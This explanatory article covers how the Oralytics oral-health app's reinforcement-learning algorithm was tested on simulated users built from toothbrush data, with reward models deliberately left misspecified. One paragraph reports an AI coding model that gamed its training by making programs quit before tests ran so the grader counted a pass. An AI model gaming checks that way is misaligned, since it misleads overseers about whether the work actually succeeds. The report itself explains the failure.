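# Testing Reinforcement-Learning Policies on Simulated Users When the Algorithm's Reward Model Is Deliberately Wrong

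## Learning algorithms that send health messages, and what a misspecified reward model is

Some health apps use reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from the results of its own choices, to decide when to send messages such as reminders to brush one's teeth or take a walk. The algorithm uses past responses to estimate when a message is worth the interruption. Before using such an algorithm on real people, researchers test it on simulated users. These are statistical models, each usually fitted to one real person's data, that produce an outcome for every situation and every choice the algorithm makes. Researchers often make the test harder on purpose by building simulated users who respond to factors the algorithm has no data on. The algorithm's reward model, which is its estimate of how people respond, then cannot be correct however long it learns.

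The practice developed around Oralytics, a smartphone app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush well. Each participant gets an electric toothbrush with sensors, and an algorithm decides when the app sends a prompt. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the main clinical trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and enrolled 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles.

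### One decision, 140 times

The Oralytics algorithm decides twice a day whether to send a participant a message, an hour before their usual morning and evening brushing times. Each participant stays in the trial for 70 days, so the algorithm makes 140 decisions per person.

What the algorithm knows at the moment of decision is the *state*. In the deployed version it consists of the time of day, how well the person has brushed over the past week, how many messages they have had lately, and whether they opened the app the day before. The *action* is 1 for sending and 0 for staying silent. The *reward* is the number the algorithm tries to raise. In the first published design, which Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*, set out, the reward was the number of seconds the person then brushed, capped at 180. The team would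 have preferred a measure of brushing quality, but the sensors of the time delivered one only if the toothbrush dock was plugged in and the user stood within a few feet of it. With better sensors the team moved to brushing time minus the seconds spent pressing too hard, again capped at 180. (The deployed algorithm learned from a surrogate reward, which also deducts a charge for messages likely to wear the person out.)

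Suppose that on a certain kind of evening a person would brush for 60 seconds on average without a message and for 70 seconds with one. The *baseline* is the expected outcome without a message, here 60 seconds. The *treatment effect*, which many papers call the advantage, is the change that the message causes in that state, here 10 seconds. To choose well at that moment, an algorithm needs only the sign of the treatment effect. A large error in the baseline does no harm if it doesn't change the estimated treatment effect.

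Oralytics uses a *contextual bandit*, an algorithm that chooses actions based on the current state to increase the immediate reward, without modeling later states. Its designers knew this was a simplification, since a message today may well make someone less receptive tomorrow. Modeling the user as a Markov decision process, in which each action also changes the probabilities of the next state, could account for such effects. But the algorithm would have to learn those probabilities from 140 noisy observations per person, using a handful of features. *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that errors in the learned probabilities would make the estimated delayed effects too unreliable to use. It also notes that underweighting future rewards is a known remedy when data are scarce, and that a bandit is the extreme case because it gives them no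 weight.

The algorithm chooses actions by *Thompson sampling*, which means it takes each action with the probability that the action is best under its current beliefs. It starts with a prior, a normal distribution over the weights in its reward model, and updates that distribution as data come in. Suppose its current belief about the treatment effect in a given state has a mean of 5 seconds and a standard deviation of 10. The probability that the true effect is above zero is about 69 per cent, so it sends the message with that probability. If more data reduced the standard deviation to 2 seconds and left the mean unchanged, the probability would exceed 99 per cent and the algorithm would rarely experiment in that state.

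In the 2022 design, the researchers kept the probability of sending a message between 0.35 and 0.75 so that analysts who later want to know whether the messages worked would have plenty of occasions with and without one. The deployed algorithm follows the same logic but uses a smoother rule to turn beliefs into probabilities. It updates its beliefs every Sunday morning, using the data collected so far from everyone in the trial. Sharing one set of parameters across many users in this way is called *pooling*.

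### Why the testing comes first

Researchers running a clinical trial cannot change its algorithm partway through, the way a shopping site can change how it recommends products. Trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health must be registered in advance, and the registered intervention includes the algorithm. If the researchers altered it during the trial, other scientists could not tell what the participants had received or repeat it. Trella and colleagues call the design decisions a "one-way door", since a poor choice would stay in place until the trial ended. The registration of the Oralytics trial, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)*, appeared on 22 November 2022, about ten months before the main trial began, and the team kept refining the algorithm in between.

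The designers also can't count on the algorithm to recover from a poor start, because it has so little to learn from. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports separate regressions for 32 people in the earlier brushing data. The average residual variance was about 3,396, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 58 seconds around the regressions' predictions. If one participant received a message at half of their 140 decision times, the difference between their average outcomes with and without a message would have a standard error of roughly 10 seconds. That is as large as the effect in the example above, even with data from the whole trial, when no decisions remain for that person. Pooling data from the planned 72 participants would reduce the standard error to a little over 1 second if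 messages affected everyone alike. They surely do not, so pooling improves precision but introduces some bias.

In other fields, engineers get around scarce data by simulating. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites the program that beat champion human drivers at Gran Turismo, a realistic racing game. Its developers could train it entirely in simulation and deploy it with no further learning because the simulator was faithful to the setting in which the program would race. No such simulator exists for a person deciding whether to brush their teeth. There are no equations of motion for that decision, and a model fitted to past behaviour captures only the regularities that appeared in the data.

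So the Oralytics team used simulation to choose a learning algorithm, not to compute the best policy (the rule that links states to actions) for deployment. They built a range of plausible users, ran each candidate algorithm on them from scratch, and kept the one that learned best across the range. A simulator can be wrong in many details and still be useful for this if its errors do not change which candidate performs best, but that is much harder to establish.

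### The brushing data

Oralytics was designed using three data sets. The first two come from studies of a monitoring system called the Remote Oral Behaviors Assessment System (ROBAS).

| | ROBAS 2 | ROBAS 3 | Oralytics pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 32 | 13 in the 2022 analysis, 31 in the 2024 one | 9 |
| Days per person | about 28 | about 90 | 35 |
| Outcome available | brushing time | brushing time and pressure | brushing time and pressure |
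| Messages sent | none | none | yes, by an early version of the algorithm |

*A Scalable System for Passively Monitoring Oral Health Behaviors Using Electronic Toothbrushes* (Shetty, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) reports ROBAS 2, a feasibility study that gave participants a sensor-equipped toothbrush and a paired phone for a month and recorded 1,242 brushing sessions. Participants later recalled brushing about 2.0 times a day, but the toothbrushes had logged 1.4. A simulator built on self-reports would therefore have produced users who brushed much more often than the real participants did.

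ROBAS 3 used newer sensors, and its pressure data let the team define brushing quality. Its participants came from a somewhat different population and brushed worse than those in ROBAS 2. In ROBAS 2, 38 per cent of the morning and evening windows contained no brushing. In ROBAS 3, the figure was 48 per cent in the 2022 analysis and 53 per cent in the 2024 analysis, where the median score was zero. An outcome that is zero about half the time and around two minutes for much of the rest is awkward to model.

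The reported participant count for ROBAS 3 changes from 13 to 31, and this is not a typo. The 2022 analysis lists 2,188 data points, which fits 13 people observed twice a day for about 84 days each, and Trella and colleagues mention there that more ROBAS 3 data were still to come. The pilot count also differs between sources, with nine participants in the design document and ten in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024).

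As the last line of the table shows, neither ROBAS study sent anyone a message. Their data can therefore show baseline brushing but contain no information on the treatment effect, which the algorithm is meant to learn. The team had to use expert judgement to build that effect into the simulator. The spring 2023 pilot did include messages, but the team decided against building a simulator on it. Data from nine people with 70 decision times each would have given very noisy models, and because the pilot data covered only 35 days, the simulator would have had to extrapolate for the second half of a 70-day trial. The team instead used the pilot to set the algorithm's prior and to estimate how often people open the app.

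### What it means for the reward model to be wrong

The reward model is the algorithm's estimate of the average reward for each state and action. The environment model is the set of equations and features that generates the simulated users' outcomes. With only two actions, the average outcome in any simulated world splits exactly into a baseline and a treatment effect, so the two models can stand side by side:

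Environment model: average outcome = B(S) + A × T(S)

Reward model: estimated average = m(S)·α + A × f(S)·β

S is the full state, including anything the algorithm cannot observe, and A is the action, 0 or 1. B(S) is the true baseline in the simulated world, and T(S) is the true treatment effect. On the second line, m(S) and f(S) are the lists of features the algorithm uses, α and β are the weights it learns, and the dot means to multiply each feature by its weight and add the results. The reward model is *misspecified* if no choice of α and β makes the second line equal the first in every state.

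Unlike having too little data, misspecification isn't fixed by collecting more. An algorithm with the right features but a poor estimate of β will improve as data accumulate, while a misspecified one will settle on a wrong answer. Suppose a message adds 20 seconds of brushing on weekdays and nothing at weekends, and the algorithm has no feature for the day of the week. Given unlimited data, and messages spread evenly over the week, it will estimate that a message adds about 14 seconds, which is wrong for every day. It will then keep interrupting people at weekends for no benefit.

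A reward model can be misspecified because it lacks a feature or because it has the wrong functional form. A linear model adds up its features, but the outcome of a simulated user who skips half of all sessions comes from a more complicated formula, so the two may disagree even when they use the same features. Both kinds of misspecification occur in the Oralytics tests. Trella and colleagues deliberately left certain features out of the algorithm to find out how well it would perform without them. Real brushing depends on illness, mood, houseguests and many other things that a toothbrush can't detect, so the algorithm will never have a correct reward model in the field and needs to do well without one.

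"Reward misspecification" has another sense in AI safety, where it usually means that designers reward the wrong thing and the system learns to exploit the gap. In March 2025, for example, researchers at OpenAI described a model being trained to write code that passed a set of tests. It learned to make the program quit before all the tests had run, which the grader counted as a pass. The error was in the reward, which was a poor measure of working code, and not in any estimate of what would earn it.

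Oralytics also has to guard against that kind of failure. It caps the reward at 180 seconds because dentists recommend two minutes, and an uncapped reward would favour messages that lead people to over-brush. But even when a reward is exactly what the designers want, the algorithm's model of it can be misspecified in the statistical sense, meaning that the error is in the algorithm's estimate of how the reward depends on states and messages. This is the sense that matters for these simulators, where the objective is taken as given.

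### Personalisation, computability, stability

The practice of testing on several simulated worlds comes from the 2022 guidelines. Trella and colleagues adapted them from a framework that the statistician Bin Yu had proposed for judging prediction algorithms by their predictability, computability and stability. Prediction is not the main purpose of an algorithm that sends messages, so they replaced predictability with *personalisation*, which is how much the algorithm raises each user's own average reward. They recommend looking at both the average over all users and the 25th percentile, because a good average can hide a group of users for whom the algorithm works badly. They also track the average at successive points in the study to see how fast the algorithm learns.

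*Computability* originally concerned efficiency, but the new version also covers any other constraints of the practical setting. For example, the Oralytics team wanted the evening decision to take account of that morning's brushing. They dropped this feature because the data reach the algorithm only after the user opens the app, and few users open it between morning and evening. A candidate's better performance in simulation is not an advantage if it depends on information that will arrive too late in real use.

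*Stability* requires the algorithm to run unattended for the length of the trial without breaking down, and to perform well across a variety of environments that the real one might resemble. The recommended procedure for testing performance across environments begins with a base simulator that reproduces existing data as closely as possible. The researchers then build variants of it, each representing a concern that somebody on the team has raised, such as that users differ from one another more than expected, that their behaviour drifts over the ten weeks, or that noise hides a small effect. They run every candidate algorithm many times in every variant.

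For the 2022 case study, the team tested six candidate algorithms in four simulated environments, made by combining two baselines with two kinds of treatment effect. In one baseline the rules of behaviour stayed fixed, and in the other they changed with the day of the study. The treatment effects were either common to all users of the same model type or drawn separately for each user. The team ran 100 simulated trials of 72 users for each algorithm in each environment.

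An obvious weakness of this approach is that designers can only build variants for problems they have thought of. Trella and colleagues concede that their four variants may have been too similar to distinguish the candidate algorithms well, and they planned more distinct ones. Four variants are still much better than one, because with a single simulator it would be hard to tell an algorithm that works for people in general from one that happens to suit the quirks of the 32 people whose brushing data the simulator was fitted to. In all four variants, the simulated users responded to features that the algorithm lacked, so every comparison used a misspecified reward model.

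## Building simulated users from recorded behaviour

ROBAS 2 recorded how many seconds each of 32 people brushed every morning and evening for 28 days, which gave 56 numbers per person, with a zero for each missed session. To simulate one of these people, the Oralytics team needed a formula that could generate new sessions resembling that person's recorded ones. Trella and colleagues describe the procedure in the 2022 guidelines, and the later Oralytics simulators follow it with small changes. The formula covers only baseline brushing, without messages, because ROBAS 2 didn't send any.

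### From a brushing record to a formula

The formula predicts brushing in each session from the time of day (morning or evening), whether it is a weekend, the person's total brushing time the day before, and the share of the past week's sessions in which they brushed. A constant term sets the person's general level of brushing. The variant in which behaviour drifts also uses the day of the study.

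An ordinary regression copes badly with so many missed sessions. The average session in ROBAS 2 lasted 86 seconds, but the completed ones averaged 138. The *zero-inflated Poisson model* deals with this by generating each session in two steps:

Intention: Z = 1 with probability 1 − sigmoid(g(S)·u), otherwise Z = 0

Brushing time: Y is a random draw from a Poisson distribution with mean exp(g(S)·v)

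Outcome: seconds brushed = Z × Y

Here g(S) is the list of feature values, and u and v are lists of weights. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts any number into a probability. Z indicates whether the person intends to brush, which no sensor can record. The Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, gives a whole number of seconds.

Suppose that for one person on a Tuesday evening, g(S)·u is −0.6 and g(S)·v is 4.9. The probability of intending to brush is then about 65 per cent, and the mean brushing time is e^4.9, or about 134 seconds. The computer draws 1 for Z and 128 for Y, and records a session of 128 seconds. Those 128 seconds count towards Wednesday's value for the previous day's brushing, so the simulated user gradually builds up their own history.

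The variance of a Poisson distribution always equals its mean, so the model gives a person who averages 138 seconds a standard deviation of about 12 seconds. Real people vary much more than that. A *hurdle model* avoids this problem by giving the spread its own parameter. Z now records whether the person brushed, which the toothbrush does observe, and Y comes from a normal distribution with mean g(S)·v and its own variance. The team used a square-root version, in which a completed session lasts Y² seconds, and a log version, in which it lasts e^Y seconds.

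### One model per person

The team first fitted a single zero-inflated Poisson model to the data from all 32 people. The simulated users resembled one another more than the real participants did, and each simulated user's sessions were also too similar. The resemblance between users is expected, since users who share one set of weights can differ only through their features and chance.

The team then fitted a separate zero-inflated Poisson model to each person. This worked for some people, but the simulated versions of those with irregular brushing times were still too regular, so the team added the hurdle models.

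Fitting a separate model to each person means estimating many weights from little data. With four features and a constant term, each of the two lists of weights has five entries, so ten weights must be estimated from 56 sessions, and only the completed sessions carry information about brushing time. If someone never missed a session in 28 days, the best fit is a brushing probability of exactly 1, which requires an infinitely large weight, and the simulated version of that person would never miss a session in ten weeks either.

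To prevent this, the team gave every weight a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, then searched for the weights with the highest posterior density, keeping the best result from several random starting points. The prior acts as a penalty proportional to the square of each weight, so a weight moves away from zero only as far as the data justify. For the person with the perfect record, a model with only a constant term would have a weight of about 2.9 in size, which leaves a 5 per cent chance of missing any given session and is more believable than no chance at all. But the prior also biases everyone's estimated chance of brushing towards 50 per cent, which is the chance when all the weights are zero.

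For each person, the team fitted all three models and kept the one whose predicted averages had the lowest root mean squared error against the recorded sessions. In the stationary version of the simulator, where the rules of behaviour stay fixed, they kept the square-root hurdle model for 9 people, the log hurdle model for 9 and the zero-inflated Poisson model for 14. In the version with drift, the counts were 7, 8 and 17.

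The team added hurdle models to get the variance right, but this rule compares models using an error measure that depends only on the predicted mean. It can therefore select a Poisson model that has the right average but far too little variation, and the checks described below suggest that this happened often.

ROBAS 2 covered 28 days, but the simulated trial lasted 70. For the version with drift, the team therefore rescaled the day of the study so that the last day of ROBAS 2 corresponded to the last day of the simulated trial, which stretched any four-week trend over ten weeks. The longer ROBAS 3 records made this unnecessary. In their reward-design study, Trella and colleagues fitted only zero-inflated Poisson models to the first 13 ROBAS 3 participants. For the deployed algorithm's simulator, they had 31 participants and reintroduced the square-root hurdle model, which was selected for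 14 of them in the stationary version and 12 in the version with drift.

### Why the hurdle model stays out of the algorithm

The team used hurdle models to generate data but did not let any candidate algorithm learn with one. A hurdle model estimates brushing time only from sessions in which the person brushed, and messages may change the sessions in which they brush.

Suppose half of a person's evenings are relaxed and half are hurried, and the algorithm can't tell which. On relaxed evenings they always brush, for 140 seconds. On hurried evenings they brush for 80 seconds if they brush at all, and a message raises the chance that they brush from 20 to 60 per cent. Messages never change how long a session lasts. Yet completed sessions average 130 seconds without messages and 117.5 seconds with them, because messages add short sessions that would not otherwise happen. A hurdle model fitted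 to this person's data would therefore appear to show that messages shorten sessions by 12.5 seconds.

Whether the user brushed is a *collider*, a variable influenced by both the message and the unobserved kind of evening. Looking only at sessions where the user brushed, or only at those where they didn't, creates a spurious link between the message and the kind of evening. This does no harm in the simulator, because the researchers set the effects of messages themselves.

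The hurdle model can still get the total effect right, though, even when it assigns the effect to the wrong component, and a bandit needs only the total to choose an action. In the example, multiplying the chance of brushing by the average length of a completed session gives 78 seconds without a message and 94 with one, and the difference of 16 seconds is correct. The zero-inflated Poisson model, which the team did allow as a candidate reward model, has much the same weakness in practice. In principle it estimates brushing time given an unobserved intention to brush. But a Poisson variable with a mean of 130 is almost never zero, so the model treats every zero as a lack of intention and, like the hurdle model, estimates brushing time only from completed sessions.

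### How closely the simulated users match real ones

Trella and colleagues checked the fitted models by simulating the ROBAS 2 study 100 times and comparing the results with the original data. The table shows their variances as standard deviations, in seconds.

| | ROBAS 2 | Simulated, stationary | Simulated, with drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed sessions | 37.7% | 40.3% | 39.8% |
| Average completed session | 137.8 | 131.3 | 134.7 |
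| Spread of all completed sessions | 48.2 | 48.9 | 47.5 |
| Spread of users' averages | 37.6 | 41.2 | 37.4 |
| Typical spread within one user | 34.1 | 37.5 | 38.4 |

(The last row must refer to completed sessions only, although the printed formula includes missed ones. Counting the zeros, the other ROBAS 2 figures imply a spread within users of about 67 seconds.)

These are close matches. The simulated users miss slightly too many sessions, which is the direction the prior would push them, and their completed sessions are up to 5 per cent too short.

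A stricter check is done separately for each person. For every session, the team divided the difference between the actual outcome and the model's prediction by the standard deviation the model implies, then squared the result. They averaged the squares for each person, and this average should be near 1 if the model has the right amount of variation. (The guidelines print the variance instead of the standard deviation, but the reported values fit only the standard deviation.)

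In the stationary version, the average over users for whether the person brushed was 0.81 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.76 to 0.86), so the models make missed sessions a little too unpredictable. For brushing time the average was 3.58 (1.90 to 5.26), which means real sessions strayed from the predictions almost twice as far as the models allow. Trella and colleagues concede that the intervals exclude 1 but still describe the result as close to 1, which is generous for brushing time.

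This result and the table, in which the simulated users vary slightly too much, can both be right if some simulated users are far too regular and others too erratic, because the two errors offset each other in an average of variances. The excess regularity probably comes from the 14 people with Poisson models. A Poisson distribution's variance equals its mean, so at an average of 138 seconds the variance is also 138, whereas the average variance within users in the data is 1,161. If the 18 people with hurdle models scored about 1 on the stricter check, the other 14 would have to average about 7 to produce the overall figure.

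Many simulated users therefore give the algorithm less noisy information about brushing time than real people would. An algorithm that fits a linear model to the total seconds gains little from this, because most of the noise it faces comes from missed sessions. By a rough calculation from the table, whether the person brushed at all accounts for about five sixths of the variance within users, and the simulated users are slightly too noisy in whether they brush. An algorithm that models intention and brushing time separately gains more, because it can isolate the brushing times, which are not noisy enough. The misfit therefore favours candidates with a zero-inflated Poisson reward model, which makes a win for a linear candidate more convincing.

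After the main trial, Trella and colleagues built a new simulator that matched the participants more closely. They fitted a zero-inflated Poisson model to each of 72 participants, excluding seven others whose data an engineering fault had spoiled. The simulated participants had a brushing score of zero at 47.3 per cent of decision times, against 47.7 per cent in the trial, and their nonzero scores averaged 131.2 seconds, against 131.5. Individual sessions were much harder to reproduce. The simulated and actual scores at the same decision time differed by 78.5 seconds (root mean square). Two unrelated draws with the same averages and variance within each person would differ by about 88 seconds, so the models capture only a little about which sessions go well. This is acceptable because a simulator needs to produce believable sequences of sessions, not forecast individual ones.

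All these checks compare the simulated users with the records the team used to fit them. Comparing them with sessions left out of the fitting would give better evidence that the simulated users behave like the people they represent.

### Drawing a trial of 72 people from a small pool

The team planned for 72 participants but had only 32 fitted users, so for each simulated trial they drew 72 users at random with replacement. Each fitted user appears 2.25 times on average, and a typical cohort includes about 29 of the 32. Copies of the same user share the same baseline weights, but the computer draws their sessions separately, so their histories diverge. Four users join each week, the rate the team expected in the real trial, so enrolment takes 18 weeks.

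A simulator that draws its users from a smaller pool copies each one more often. The reward-design simulator drew its 72 users from 13 fitted ones, so each appeared about 5.5 times on average. *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (2024) draws its simulated users from the nine pilot participants, so a cohort of 72 would contain eight copies of each on average. The Oralytics design document describes the data from these participants as too limited for building a simulator.

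Copying users from the pool roughly preserves the variation between them, but it can't add anyone new. Suppose one person in 50 has some unusual habit, such as brushing only at weekends. A sample of 32 has a 52 per cent chance of including nobody with that habit, while a real trial of 72 has a 77 per cent chance of including at least one. The trial could therefore include a kind of user on whom the algorithm was never tested.

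Running 100 simulated trials averages out the randomness in which simulated users enter a cohort and how their sessions turn out, but every trial draws on the same 32 people from ROBAS 2. The standard errors across trials therefore leave out the uncertainty about who happened to join ROBAS 2. This omission matters most for the 25th percentile, because the bottom quarter of the pool is only eight people in ROBAS 2 and about three in the simulator built from 13 people.

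The simulator built after the main trial has a model for each of the 72 participants, so it doesn't need copies. Each simulated participant enters on the real person's start date and opens the app on randomly chosen days, at the rate observed for that person. The simulator was built too late to help design the algorithm for that trial, but the team planned to use analyses based on it when redesigning the algorithm for the next phase.

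## Withholding features from the algorithm

The Oralytics team gave the algorithm only some of the features in the formulas that simulate brushing. In the 2022 guidelines, Trella and colleagues say they held back two features "to detect the robustness of RL algorithm candidates to a misspecified reward model". One is the share of the past week's sessions in which the person brushed. The other is whether it is a weekend, which the algorithm may use to predict the baseline but not the treatment effect. The reward-design study gives much the same reason for its choice of features.

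The team could easily have given the algorithm both features. The share of sessions comes from the same toothbrush records as the previous day's brushing, which the algorithm does use. Trella and colleagues explain in the design document for the deployed algorithm that participants choose separate brushing times for weekdays and weekends, so the app also has to keep track of weekends. The withheld features are best understood as stand-ins for influences on brushing that toothbrushes don't record.

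### The features in three simulators

In the table, "both" means that a feature enters the baseline and the treatment effect. Every model also has a constant term.

| Feature | Guidelines: simulated user | Guidelines: algorithm | Reward design: simulated user | Reward design: algorithm | *Replicable Bandits*: simulated user | *Replicable Bandits*: algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time of day | both | both | both | both | both | both |
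| Brushing the day before | both | both | both | – | – | – |
| Weekend | both | baseline | both | baseline | both | – |
| Share of past week's sessions with brushing | baseline | – | baseline | – | – | – |
| Day of the study | both, in the version with drift | – | both | – | both | – |
| Weighted average of past week's brushing | – | – | habituation only | both | both | both |
| Weighted average of past week's messages | – | – | habituation only | both | both | both |
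| App opened the day before | – | – | – | – | both | both |

In the guidelines, every feature the algorithm has also drives the simulated outcome, so the algorithm lacks information but has nothing superfluous.

In the reward-design study, the algorithm's features overlap with those in the simulator's formulas for brushing, but neither set contains the other. Trella and colleagues replaced the previous day's brushing with a weighted average over the past 14 sessions, in which each session has 13/14 of the weight of the next. The latest session gets 11 per cent of the total weight and the oldest 4 per cent. The previous day's two sessions, which the simulator uses to generate the outcome, make up only about a fifth of the average, so the algorithm gets this information in diluted form. The algorithm also gets a weighted average of recent messages, which does not appear in the formulas for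 brushing. However, the simulator uses both averages to determine when a user has tired of messages.

The simulated users in *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* respond to seven features, including the constant term, but the algorithm has only five. Its baseline and treatment effect both omit the weekend indicator and the time since the start of the study. The paper is mainly about whether analyses done after a trial would give the same answer if someone repeated the trial, so a wrong reward model matters for statisticians as well as participants.

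The mismatch remained in the simulations run before the real trial. The deployed algorithm has the same five features as the one in *Replicable Bandits*. The baseline in its pre-trial simulator depends on the same features as in the guidelines, except that the previous day's brushing score replaces the previous day's brushing time. Apart from the constant term, the time of day is the only feature in both baselines. The algorithm's baseline includes whether the person opened the app, which the simulated baseline omits. The algorithm can learn a weight of zero for a useless feature, so including one does not make the reward model misspecified, but learning that weight takes data.

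### Five kinds of mismatch

By withholding the share of recent sessions in which the person brushed, a baseline feature, the team also partly withheld a treatment-effect feature. An algorithm needs only the treatment effect to choose well, but in these simulators anything that changes the baseline also changes how many seconds of brushing a message adds. Suppose a message raises the log-odds of brushing (the logarithm of the chance of brushing divided by the chance of not brushing) by 0.5 and leaves the length of a session at 130 seconds. In a bad week, when the person has a 50 per cent chance of brushing, the message raises that chance to 62 per cent and adds 16 seconds on average. In a good week, when the chance is already 90 per cent, the message raises it to 94 per cent and adds 5 seconds. Without the withheld feature, the algorithm can distinguish these weeks only by the previous day's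 brushing, which is a much noisier guide.

**A missing treatment-effect feature.** The weekend indicator in the guidelines is a clear example. The algorithm can learn that people brush less on Saturdays, but it can't learn that messages work better then. The worked example below shows when this matters.

Trella and colleagues included the day of the study in the simulator to make behaviour drift realistically, but left it out of the algorithm because none of their candidate algorithms has a reward model that can change freely over time. Suppose a message adds 20 seconds on the first day and the effect declines steadily to zero on day 70. If everyone joins on the same day, an algorithm that weights all its data equally will estimate an effect of 10 seconds at the end, when the true effect is zero.

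A missing trend can also spoil the analysis after a trial. *Replicable Bandits* gives an example in which each person has two decision times. A message has no effect at the first and lowers the reward by 0.25 at the second, but the algorithm assumes that the effect is constant. Its estimate from the first decision time is therefore positive or negative by chance, and it uses that estimate to decide how often to send at the second. If it sends with 90 per cent probability when the estimate is positive and 10 per cent when it is negative, the average reward per decision will be about −0.11 in half of all repetitions of the trial and −0.01 in the other half. The average reward still varies in this way between simulated trials with 100,000 people, because a larger trial reduces the noise in the estimate but leaves it equally likely to be positive or negative.

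The linear candidates would have the wrong functional form for these simulated users even if they included every feature. The zero-inflated Poisson candidate comes closer, but it does not match the users generated by hurdle models. It is also harder to learn because it has 14 weights, compared with the linear model's 10. The linear model's posterior has an exact update formula, while the zero-inflated model's posterior needs an approximation that takes more computation and is less stable.

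The damage from a wrong form depends on the shape of the true effect. In another example from *Replicable Bandits*, a feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A message helps when the feature is near either end of this range and does harm in the middle, so the right policy is to send only when the feature is in roughly the top or bottom fifth. The straight line that best fits this effect is flat at zero, so no amount of data will lead a linear model to that policy.

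These two examples are extreme because the effect that the algorithm can estimate is exactly zero in both, and chance alone decides what it does. The paper's Oralytics simulation is more reassuring. When the weekend and the time trend were withheld from the algorithm, 95 per cent confidence intervals for average brushing quality contained the correct value in 94 to 95 per cent of simulated trials.

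Each simulated user has their own weights, so an algorithm that pools everyone's data would have the wrong reward model for most users even if it had every feature and the right form. If messages add 20 seconds for half the users and nothing for the rest, and no feature separates the two groups, the shared estimate will be 10 seconds. The guidelines also test candidates that pool users in groups of four and candidates that learn from each user separately. Learning separately avoids this error but leaves much less data to learn from.

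Only two of these five mismatches, the missing baseline and treatment-effect features, are there purely to make the test harder. The other three follow from choices the team made for the real trial, where data are scarce and the software has to run unattended. *Replicable Bandits* states more generally that a model simple enough to learn from noisy data is "likely misspecified", because its designers accept some bias in exchange for less variance.

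Practical limits would leave gaps in the features anyway. The guidelines mention location and the user's schedule as things an algorithm would ideally consider, but the team's small engineering budget and delays in getting data from the app limited the choice. Even the features they kept can be out of date. The deployed system prepares each day's features at around 4 a.m. but treats the evening session as unfinished until the next morning's decision time, so the averages the algorithm uses that day usually omit the previous night's brushing.

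### What a missing weekend feature costs

A wrong estimate does harm only if it leads to a wrong decision. Suppose a message adds 2 seconds of brushing on a weekday and 30 seconds on a weekend day, and it has to add more than 10 seconds to be worth the interruption. To keep things simple, suppose there is one decision time a day. An algorithm without a weekend feature can estimate only the average effect:

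(5 × 2 + 2 × 30) / 7 = 10 seconds

This is exactly the threshold, so the algorithm has no reason to prefer sending or staying silent. Counting each interruption as a cost of 10 seconds, sending every day gains 40 seconds at the weekend and loses 40 over the five weekdays, which is no better than never sending at all. An algorithm that has the weekend feature will send only at weekends and gain

2 × (30 − 10) = 40 seconds a week.

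Now suppose there is no penalty for interrupting users, so a message is worth sending whenever it adds any brushing. Both algorithms will send a message every day, and both will gain 70 seconds of brushing a week. The algorithm without the weekend feature still overestimates the effect by 8 seconds on weekdays and underestimates it by 20 seconds at weekends, but these errors do not change any decisions. The same is true if the threshold is 40 seconds, because neither algorithm will send any messages.

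The missing feature causes a loss only when the threshold is between 2 and 30 seconds. The loss rises from zero at a threshold of 2 to 40 seconds a week at 10, then falls back to zero at 30. The example is therefore the worst case for these two effects.

In Oralytics the threshold starts at zero, since the probability of sending depends on the likelihood that a message will increase the reward. Trella and colleagues show in the reward-design study that, when the reward includes a penalty for sending, the best action is to send only if the expected gain in brushing exceeds the penalty. The surrogate reward raises the threshold for people who have recently received many messages. Whether a missing weekend feature matters can therefore depend on how many messages the person has recently received.

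The limits on the probability of sending also reduce the loss from withholding the weekend feature. Under the limits in the guidelines, and with a threshold of 10 seconds, an algorithm with the feature does best by sending with probability 0.75 at weekends and 0.35 on weekdays. It then gains 0.75 × 40 − 0.35 × 40 = 16 seconds a week, compared with 40 without limits. The reward-design simulations use wider limits, 0.1 and 0.9, which would raise the gain to 32 seconds. Without the feature, the algorithm gains nothing at any constant probability, so narrower limits leave a smaller difference for the test to detect.

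Researchers can therefore withhold an influential feature and still set an easy test. If simulated messages never reduce brushing, and nothing raises the threshold above zero, then sending a message is never worse than not sending one, whatever the value of the withheld feature. Withholding the feature can still slow the algorithm's learning.

To measure how much performance an algorithm loses when a feature is withheld, researchers would need to run it with and without that feature. The six candidates in the guidelines all had the same restricted set of features, so their scores can be used to rank them under a wrong reward model, but not to measure how much any of them lost because the model was wrong. Running each candidate again with the weekend indicator restored would have allowed researchers to measure that loss. Trella and colleagues left the choice of features for later work.

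### Mismatches nobody built in

A test with withheld features provides some evidence about factors that nobody thought of, because a missing factor's effect on the algorithm depends on how the factor behaves statistically, not on what it is. Suppose messages work better when there are houseguests instead of at weekends, and guests are present on a random two days in seven. An algorithm with no feature for houseguests will estimate the same average effect of 10 seconds and lose the same 40 seconds a week on average. The result for weekends also applies to any unrecorded factor that is about as common and as strong, provided it is no more closely related than weekends are to the features the algorithm has.

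The guidelines apply similar reasoning to unobserved factors in general. Stable traits, such as personality or family composition, appear in the data as differences between users. Events that affect everyone, such as a new pandemic wave, appear as drift, and day-to-day changes in mood, stress and company appear as noise. A simulator with varied users, drift and plenty of noise can therefore represent many factors its designers never listed.

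This reasoning breaks down for factors that behave differently from the withheld ones. The weekend comes round whatever the algorithm does, but irritation with the app may depend on how many messages it has sent. A person who becomes irritated might turn off notifications, after which sending has no effect at all. Testing with a withheld weekend feature reveals little about this, because the algorithm's own choices never change when weekends occur. (The rule for simulating habituation covers one version of the problem.)

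Withholding more features from the algorithm would not expose errors in the recorded outcome. If someone travels with an old toothbrush that doesn't record brushing, the records will show missed sessions even though the person brushed. A simulated user fitted to those records will also miss sessions, and the researchers will score every candidate against the wrong outcome.

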